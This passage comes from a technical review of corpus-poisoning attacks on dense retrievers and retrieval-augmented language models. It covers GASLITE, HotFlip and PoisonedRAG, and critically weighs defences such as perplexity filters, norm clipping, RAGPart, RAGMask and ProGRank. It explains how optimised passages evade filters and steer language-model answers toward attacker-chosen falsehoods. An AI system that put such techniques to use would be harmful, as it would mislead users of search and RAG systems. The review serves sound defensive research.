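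With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.50 to 0.99. With 50 passages, success rates were below 1% on four models and between 6% and 10% on the other three, so the correlation depends heavily on what those three have in common. This correlation was also one of 36 in the analysis, which covered two measures of geometry, six kinds of disturbance and three datasets. Li and colleagues report no similar link with poisoning on Natural Questions or HotpotQA, though it should have been easier to find on HotpotQA, where success rates ranged from 0% to 55%.

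Their other measure, IsoScore, is higher when the embeddings vary more equally across all dimensions. The anisotropy hypothesis therefore predicts that attacks are less successful when IsoScore is higher. The correlations with attack success were instead positive, at 0.65 on Natural Questions, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO, although none was statistically significant. The result evidently depends on the measure used, and "anisotropy" can refer to properties that do not occur together.

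To test for causation, Li and colleagues trained the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding with a penalty on similar document embeddings. On FiQA, the average cosine fell from 0.80 to 0.14 without making ordinary retrieval worse, as nDCG@10 remained at 35.5. The retriever did not become consistently better at handling misspelt or reworded queries. The team did not attack the retrained model with poisoned passages, so the experiment does not show whether spreading out the embeddings would prevent poisoning.

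Model size may also matter. Within the Qwen3-Embedding family, the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% with 8 billion. But on Natural Questions, the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the largest one.

### Separating geometry from the search for text

Ben-Tov and Sharif simulate a "perfect" attack by inserting vectors directly into the index, each in the direction of one query group's centroid. This requires no text, so it takes far less computation than GASLITE. Comparing the two attacks separates the limit set by the geometry of the embedding space from the difficulty of finding text that embeds close to the ideal vector.

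For arbitrary queries, the simulated rates of the five cosine models range from 81.1% on Arctic to 1.1% on aMPNet, and the models rank in the same order with the passages GASLITE actually crafts. Most of the difference between them therefore exists before the search for text begins. The simulation is better evidence that geometry matters than a correlation with average cosine, because it uses the actual positions of the queries and the genuine passages. It also accounts for Arctic, which average cosine does not.

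The search for text then determines how much of this potential an attacker achieves. For arbitrary queries, GASLITE reached 97% of the simulated rate on Contriever and 87% on Contriever-MS, but only 20% to 33% on E5, Arctic, GTR-T5, mMPNet and ANCE. Embedding length may explain much of this difference, because a longer embedding can make up for a slightly wrong direction on Contriever but not on a model that uses cosine similarity.

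With ten passages aimed at one concept, GASLITE achieved most of the simulated success on every model. Queries on one concept lie closer together, so a vector at their centre probably beats the genuine passages by a wider margin, and a text embedded slightly off-centre can still succeed. The margin is smaller when the queries are scattered. On E5, for example, a text whose cosine with the centroid is 0.975 has an average similarity 2.5% lower than the ideal vector's. If the ideal average were 0.90, the loss would be about 0.02, more than the difference between the best and third-best genuine passages in the Hopalong Cassidy example.

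The simulated rate is not a strict upper bound, partly because of the grouping and the cap on vector length. Another reason is that, within a group, the centroid maximises average similarity rather than the number of queries for which the vector beats the tenth-ranked passage. GASLITE can therefore end at a point that reaches more queries than the centroid does. Ben-Tov and Sharif report that it beat the simulation in some attacks on Contriever-MS, where the embeddings of real passages can exceed the length cap. However, even the best search would fall short of the simulated rate if no text had an embedding near a given centroid.

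### Contriever as an atypical case

Contriever is vulnerable partly because its adversarial passages can have very long embeddings. The directions of its embeddings also favour the attacker, since vectors no longer than those of some genuine passages still reached 96.1% of arbitrary queries in the simulation. Contriever is also the weakest of the nine retrievers at ordinary search on MS MARCO, with an nDCG@10 of 20.6, compared with 36.5 to 41.8 for the others. It often ranks relevant passages poorly, which may make them easier for adversarial passages to outrank.

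Even a very crude attack partly works on Contriever. When Ben-Tov and Sharif filled one passage with sample queries on a concept, Contriever retrieved it for 16.4% of the unseen queries, and the other eight retrievers retrieved it for none.

They suggest that retrievers are more vulnerable to queries unlike those in their training data, since Contriever is the only one of the nine not trained on MS MARCO. This can be only part of the explanation. Contriever-MS was trained on MS MARCO, yet one passage still reached 99.2% of queries on a concept. DPR-nq was trained only on Natural Questions, but HotFlip did not succeed more often against it on MS MARCO. Training on MS MARCO did seem to help Contriever-MS with arbitrary queries, where GASLITE succeeded far less often against it than against Contriever.

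Contriever appears in at least four earlier papers on poisoning, according to Ben-Tov and Sharif, so its peculiarities have strongly influenced the field. A study that used only Contriever would greatly overestimate the risk to most other retrievers. It could also misjudge search methods, since even random token replacement does well on Contriever. It would probably overrate filters on vector length too, because they cannot detect an attack that leaves the length unchanged.

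## Tests of defences and of complete systems

A defence against corpus poisoning has to use some property that separates adversarial passages from genuine ones. Gradient-optimised passages read as gibberish, some have embeddings with very large norms, and their scores may depend on a few tokens. A defence may also delete or demote genuine passages, slow down each search or need more storage.

### Perplexity filters

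A language model assigns a low probability to strings that nobody would write. Perplexity turns this into a single number. For a passage with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. The filter deletes passages whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. It scores each passage once, before indexing, so it adds nothing to search time.

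Zhong and colleagues found that the language model GPT-2 could almost perfectly separate Wikipedia passages from ten adversarial passages made for Contriever. Ten passages for one retriever is a small sample, but the result is unsurprising given how strange the adversarial passages look.

False positives matter because adversarial passages are rare. A filter that wrongly deleted one genuine passage in a thousand would remove about 8,800 genuine passages from MS MARCO to catch perhaps ten adversarial ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif avoided false positives by setting their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage. The filter still caught the ordinary GASLITE passages made for E5. The drawback is that a single garbled table or list of part numbers, which a large web corpus may well contain, could raise the threshold enough to let adversarial passages through.

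Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured perplexity for four retrievers. They used HotFlip to add tokens to irrelevant documents so that the retriever would return them for a known query. The table gives the GPT-2 perplexity of the resulting documents:

| Document | Natural Questions | FiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 143 | 143 |
| HotFlip, made for ANCE | 5,726 | 466 |
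| HotFlip, made for Contriever | 989 | 274 |
| HotFlip, made for GTE Large | 224 | 113 |
| HotFlip, made for Multilingual E5 | 113 | 86 |

They conclude that perplexity filters work against gradient-based attacks, but three of these eight perplexities are lower than the figure for unmodified documents. No threshold could catch such documents without deleting a large share of the genuine ones. The attack on Multilingual E5 succeeded on only 18% of Natural Questions queries and 21% of FiQA queries because the search stopped after 30 steps with 30 candidates each. A longer search raised the rate on Natural Questions to 90%, and may also have made the text stranger.

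A perplexity filter does not work against an attacker who copies the expected query into a document, because a query is ordinary language. Documents with a copied query had perplexities of 119 and 100, again lower than those of the unmodified documents.

### Limits on vector length

With a dot-product retriever, an operator can look for unusually long embeddings, since length raises a passage's score. Zhong and colleagues tested clipping, which shortens every passage embedding longer than a limit $\alpha$ and leaves its direction unchanged:

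$$E_{\text{clip}}(p)=E_P(p)\,\frac{\min(\lVert E_P(p)\rVert,\alpha)}{\lVert E_P(p)\rVert}$$

The formula in their paper has the fraction upside down, which would make long embeddings even longer, but the results leave no doubt about what they meant. They applied clipping to Contriever on Natural Questions, with 50 adversarial passages in the corpus. The table gives the ASR@20, and the retriever's top-20 accuracy without an attack:

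| Limit $\alpha$ | Attack success rate | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Close to 0 | 0.0% | 49.8% |

A limit of 1.75 on embedding length nearly eliminated the attack but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. As the limit approaches zero, all embeddings have the same length, so the retriever in effect ranks by cosine similarity. This lowers Contriever's accuracy by 6.9 points, which suggests that the lengths of genuine embeddings carry some information about relevance.

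Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that deletes every passage whose embedding is longer than the longest genuine one, instead of shortening the embedding. Again there were no false positives, and the filter caught GASLITE's ordinary passages for Contriever-MS. Clipping does less harm to a genuine passage with an unusually long embedding, because the passage stays in the index and can still rank highly if its embedding points in a similar direction to the query's.

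Both methods take almost no computation because the embeddings already exist. But they can help only against attacks that rely on the length of the embedding vectors, so they can't protect retrievers that use cosine similarity, including most of the newer ones built on language models.

### Splitting and masking documents

Pathmanathan and colleagues developed two defences that do not depend on how natural a document looks. The first, RAGPart, splits each document into $N$ fragments and embeds them separately. It averages the embeddings of every combination of $k$ fragments and puts each combination in its own index. For each query, RAGPart searches all the indexes and returns the documents that appear most often in the results.

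With five fragments and combinations of three, each document has ten averaged embeddings. Suppose one fragment contains all the optimised tokens and has a dot product of 0.9 with the query, while the other four fragments each score 0.1. Each averaged embedding scores the mean of its three fragments' scores, so the six combinations that include the poisoned fragment score 0.37 and the other four score 0.1. A genuine document whose fragments all score 0.5 ranks above the poisoned document in all ten indexes.

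The method relies on fragments of a genuine document having similar embeddings. Contriever's training directly encourages this similarity. Pathmanathan and colleagues report similar behaviour in the other retrievers, though the accuracy figures below suggest it is much weaker in some of them.

The RAGPart paper also gives a condition under which a majority vote should exclude a poisoned document. It assumes that one poisoned fragment is never enough to get a combination retrieved, but that two always are. If two of the five fragments are poisoned, three of the ten combinations contain both, so the poisoned document loses the vote. If three are poisoned, seven combinations contain at least two of them, and the guarantee fails. In Zhong and colleagues' attack the whole passage consists of optimised tokens, so every fragment is poisoned and the guarantee does not apply. RAGPart may still work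 against such passages, because the attacker optimised the whole passage rather than its fragments, but that needs a separate test.

The second defence, RAGMask, runs at search time. It retrieves more documents than it needs, hides a few tokens of each document at a time, and recalculates the document's similarity to the query. If hiding the tokens lowers the similarity by more than a threshold $\delta$, RAGMask removes them. It then ranks the documents again.

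The experiments used 512 queries from each of two datasets, with three irrelevant documents per query for the attacker to promote. This is the easier known-query attack, so the results do not directly measure protection against passages aimed at unseen queries. The table gives results on Natural Questions, in percent. The last three columns show how often the retriever found at least one correct document without an attack:

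| Retriever | HotFlip success, no defence | With RAGPart | With RAGMask | Correct document found, no defence | With RAGPart | With RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 87 | 0 | 7 | 78 | 54 | 69 |
| ANCE | 61 | 1 | 4 | 55 | 18 | 35 |
| Multilingual E5 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 76 | 80 |
| GTE Large | 10 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 49 | 59 |

RAGPart and RAGMask both stopped nearly all the attacks, including copied queries. On Contriever, their success rate fell from 78% to 3% with RAGPart and 4% with RAGMask. Spreading the optimised tokens through the document did not help the attacker much.

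RAGPart and RAGMask both made retrieval less accurate, although Pathmanathan and colleagues describe them as preserving the retriever's usefulness. With RAGPart, ANCE found a correct document for only 18% of queries instead of 55%. The average loss over the four retrievers was about 25 percentage points with RAGPart and 13 with RAGMask. An operator using either defence would make search noticeably worse for everyone to prevent an attack that may never happen.

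RAGMask probably harms genuine documents because their similarity to a query can also depend on a few words, and RAGMask may remove the words that make a document relevant.

The RAGMask figures in the table also come from two different settings. The attack columns use masks of ten tokens and the accuracy columns use masks of one, so they do not show that one configuration achieves both results. A separate experiment on FiQA used the same settings for both measures. It tested an attack in which a language model rewrites a document in fluent text so that the retriever returns it. The table gives the results with ten-token masks:

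| Threshold $\delta$ | Attack success rate | Correct document found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 74% |

Without a defence, the retriever found a correct document for 74% of queries. A strict threshold gives good protection but lowers this figure by eight percentage points, while a threshold that does not lower it still lets through about half of the attacks.

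The undefended success rate in this experiment was probably about 57%, not the 95% that Pathmanathan and colleagues give. In the last row, the success rate is 57% for every mask length tried. The threshold there is 0.5, which is so high that RAGMask should remove almost nothing. A fall from 57% to 7% is still large.

RAGPart mainly increases storage. With ten embeddings per document, the Natural Questions corpus needs 26.8 million vectors instead of 2.68 million. At 768 dimensions and four bytes per number, they take up about 82 GB instead of 8 GB. Each query also requires ten searches. RAGMask needs no extra storage but runs the encoder many times per query. For 50 candidate documents of 100 tokens each, masking ten tokens at a time would require 500 runs, plus another 50 to embed the cleaned documents.

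### Reranking by stability

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) starts from a similar idea, that an optimised passage's score depends on a few fragile features. It leaves the text unchanged and lowers a passage's rank if the gradient of its score, rather than the score itself, is unstable under small disturbances.

For each query and candidate passage, ProGRank makes 20 runs. In each run it hides about 10% of the passage's tokens at random and switches on dropout, which randomly disables parts of the encoder. It then calculates the gradient $g_r$ of the similarity with respect to a small set of the retriever's parameters. This gradient measures how the score would respond to a change in the model, whereas HotFlip's gradient guides changes to the text.

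One measure of stability is the agreement between the gradients from the $R$ runs:

$$\mathrm{Rep}=\frac{\big\lVert\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}g_r\big\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

If two runs both give (1, 0), $\mathrm{Rep}$ is 1. If they give (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 0.71, and if they give (1, 0) and (−1, 0), it is 0. The passage's first penalty is $-\log\mathrm{Rep}$, which is 0 when the runs agree perfectly. A second penalty, with a maximum of 6, depends on how far the least stable runs deviate from the average gradient. ProGRank adds the two penalties, multiplies the sum by a weight and subtracts the result from the passage's cosine similarity.

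Yin and colleagues intend the weight to be near 1 for passages that score well above a reference value and near 0 for those well below it, so that the penalties affect only likely results. Their formula does not achieve this, because the weight is a logistic function of the difference in cosine similarity. That difference is always between -2 and 2, so the weight is always between 0.12 and 0.88. A passage 0.3 above the reference value gets a weight of 0.57, and one 0.3 below it gets 0.43.

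ProGRank's penalties can also outweigh the similarity, so it may rank some passages more by stability than by relevance. Under the published formula, a deviation of 10% in the least stable runs gives a second penalty of 0.5, and a deviation of 50% gives 4.3. Even at half weight, the difference is 1.9, almost the full range of cosine similarity.

The tests used 100 queries from each of three datasets, with 50 clean passages per query instead of a full corpus. The attacks were PoisonedRAG, LIAR-RAG and Joint-GCG, which all try to make a language model give a chosen wrong answer to a known question. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, ProGRank reduced the share of queries with a poisoned passage in the top 50 to about 30%. This is a strict test because, with exactly 50 clean passages, the top 50 is free of poison only if every clean passage outranks every poisoned one. That happened for about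 70% of queries.

Yin and colleagues then gave the top five passages to three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had another model judge the answers. They compared ProGRank with GRADA, which reranks passages using a graph of their similarities, GMTP, which looks for improbable tokens, and RAGuard, which repeatedly leaves out one passage and checks the effect. The table gives averages over the three datasets, calculated from the published figures:

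| Defence | Answers the attacker wanted | Correct answers under attack | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 9% | – |
| GRADA | 5% | 43% | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 6% | 22% | 14.6 |
| RAGuard | 36% | 40% | 118.2 |
| ProGRank | 0% | 41% | 4.7 |

ProGRank prevented more attacks than the other defences, but GRADA prevented nearly as many, took a fifth of the time and led to correct answers slightly more often. A delay of nearly five seconds is long for a search engine, but matters less in a system that already takes several seconds to write an answer.

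The rate of 0% may be less certain than it looks. Yin and colleagues set aside 80 queries per dataset for this test, but several of the standard deviations for ProGRank match those of only ten yes-or-no outcomes. For example, four correct answers out of ten give exactly the 0.400 ± 0.516 that appears in three places. If some results rest on ten queries, seeing no successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%.

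In tests without an attack, the F1 score on HotpotQA, which measures the answer's word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.440 to 0.304 with ProGRank. On Natural Questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 17.5% to 22.5%, but the standard deviation was about 11 points, so the rise is probably noise.

### Keyword and hybrid search

An operator could also add keyword search, since the optimised passages in Zhong and colleagues' test never reached the top 20 results of BM25, a keyword-ranking method. BM25 alone would not match synonyms, so a hybrid system runs both keyword and dense searches and merges the results.

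One common rule for merging dense and keyword results gives a passage $1/(60+r)$ points for rank $r$ in each list and adds the points. An adversarial passage that ranks first in the dense search and nowhere in the keyword search gets 1/61, or 0.0164. A genuine passage ranked 20th in both gets 2/80, or 0.025, and outranks it, as does any other passage in the top 61 of both lists. If at least ten passages meet that condition, the adversarial passage drops out of the top ten.

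This is only a calculation, and the result depends on how much the two lists overlap. They overlap least when relevant passages use different words from the query, which is when dense retrieval is most useful. Zhong and colleagues tested keyword search on its own, not combined with a dense retriever. A hybrid should help most against passages aimed at a broad range of queries, and less when the attacker knows the query, because a passage that contains the query's words can rank well in both searches.

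### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these experiments optimise passages against an undefended retriever and then switch the defence on. This favours the defence, because any change to how a system scores passages can spoil those optimised for the old scores. The transfer tests showed how fragile such passages are, so almost any change can be expected to reduce the success rate sharply, even if the new system is no harder to attack from scratch.

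The 0.6% success rate on the clipped index was measured with passages optimised before clipping, so it does not show whether an attacker who knew about the clipping would also fail. The RAGPart and RAGMask results have the same limitation. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried a longer HotFlip search on Multilingual E5, but still aimed it at the undefended retriever. The attack succeeded on 90% of queries without a defence and on no more than 6% with either defence. They argue that adapting an attack to RAGPart would be difficult, which may be right, but they did not test it.

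In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, a perplexity filter and a filter on vector length were both almost perfect against unmodified attacks. Attacks optimised to evade the filters kept most of their success against the perplexity filter and still reached 9.6% of queries despite the filter on vector length. Testing a defence only on unmodified attacks therefore does not show that it is robust.

Yin and colleagues tested ProGRank against attacks designed to evade it. On average, no more than 5% of answers on any dataset were the ones the attacker wanted. This is better evidence than there is for the other defences, but the paper gives few details of the evasive attacks, so the low rate could be due to weak attacks rather than a strong defence.

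Defences at the retrieval stage cannot stop some poisoned documents. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that Mount Everest is in Spain. A retriever cannot filter it out because it measures relevance rather than truth, and the document is about as relevant to a question about the mountain's location as a correct one. Such a document needs no optimised tokens, so removing all gradient-optimised passages would still leave a system open to ordinary misinformation.

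### From an inserted passage to an answer

In a complete system, a passage has to get through several steps besides retrieval before it affects anyone.

Before a poisoned passage can be retrieved, it has to survive moderation and then the splitting of documents into chunks. Retrieval-only tests leave out both steps, and both would probably lower the attack's success rate.

Many retrieval tests count an attack as successful if its passage ranks in the top 20, but the language models in Yin and colleagues' tests received only five passages. When Su and colleagues attacked ANCE, the passage reached the top five far less often than the top 20.

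Many systems rerank the results with a cross-encoder after retrieval. The attacker did not optimise against this model, so gibberish passages would have to transfer to it to keep their high rank. Such passages rarely transfer between dense retrievers, so an ordinary reranker may be a useful defence even though it is meant to improve relevance. The ProGRank comparison does not show whether this is the case, because the defensive rerankers in it use other signals.

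Even if they reach the user or the language model, the passages in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments carry no message, so at most they displace a useful result. From a separate test on Contriever with a fixed message, Zhong and colleagues infer that users would see the message after two or three queries. This is about right for ten passages, where the success rate of 59.6% means that 84% of users would have the message in their results after two queries and 93% after three. With one passage, the success rate is 11.7%, and a user would need between eight and nine queries on average. Both calculations assume that people read all 20 results, and they apply to the retriever that is easiest to attack.

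An adversarial passage may also appear in the results without displacing much. Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a search for phone recommendations on E5, with an invented brand competing against real ones. Ten plain advertisements for the invented brand never reached the top ten. After GASLITE optimised them, they appeared for 76% of the held-out queries, but the best-known competitor still appeared for 75%, down from 77.5%. The attack succeeded by the usual measure, but most users would still have seen the established brands.

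#### The language model's answer

Su and colleagues tested whether a better search method leads to more wrong answers. They took the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, which uses HotFlip to get its passages retrieved, and replaced HotFlip with AGGD. The table gives the share of questions for which the attack succeeded:

| Language model | MS MARCO, HotFlip | MS MARCO, AGGD | Natural Questions, HotFlip | Natural Questions, AGGD |
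|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

AGGD outperformed HotFlip by about one percentage point on average but did worse in three of the 14 comparisons. In the retrieval tests on ANCE, it had led by more than 15 points.

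AGGD probably improved little on HotFlip in PoisonedRAG because retrieval was already easy. PoisonedRAG targets one known question at a time and, in its standard configuration, adds five passages for each. HotFlip's passages probably reached the language model for nearly every question, so the remaining failures would come from the language model. Consistent with this, the success rate on Natural Questions with HotFlip ranged from 0.67 on Vicuna-33B to 0.96 on GPT-4, although the search method was the same. The choice of retriever may also matter, since AGGD had a clear advantage only on ANCE even in the broad attacks.

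GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer most often on both datasets. A model that follows the supplied passages closely will also follow false ones, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. All seven models date from 2023 or earlier, so current models may treat suspicious passages differently.

The measured success rate also depends on how researchers judge the answers. Yin and colleagues scored LIAR-RAG on MS MARCO, without a defence, in two ways. Its success rate was 59% when they counted answers that contained the attacker's wording but not the correct answer, and 80% when a language model judged the answers. This 21-point gap is larger than many of the differences between attacks, so answer-level rates from different papers are no easier to compare than retrieval rates.

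A system can have a low attack success rate and still give poor answers. With ProGRank, the system almost never gave the answer the attacker wanted, but only about 41% of its answers were correct. The rest were wrong in some other way, unclear, or admissions that the model did not know. An attacker who only wants to make a system less useful could count that as a success.

#### Evidence from real applications

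Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE passages on a real chat application, run locally with 20 generated questions. The passages reached the language model for most questions and changed the tone of about a third of the answers. This is the most realistic test described here because the application processed the documents in its own way, but 20 questions on one subject give only a rough estimate of the risk.

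In these tests, the researchers controlled the corpora and inserted the passages themselves, so the results show what an attacker could do after getting text into the index. The tests do not show that anyone has used gradient-optimised passages against a deployed search engine, and they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens.
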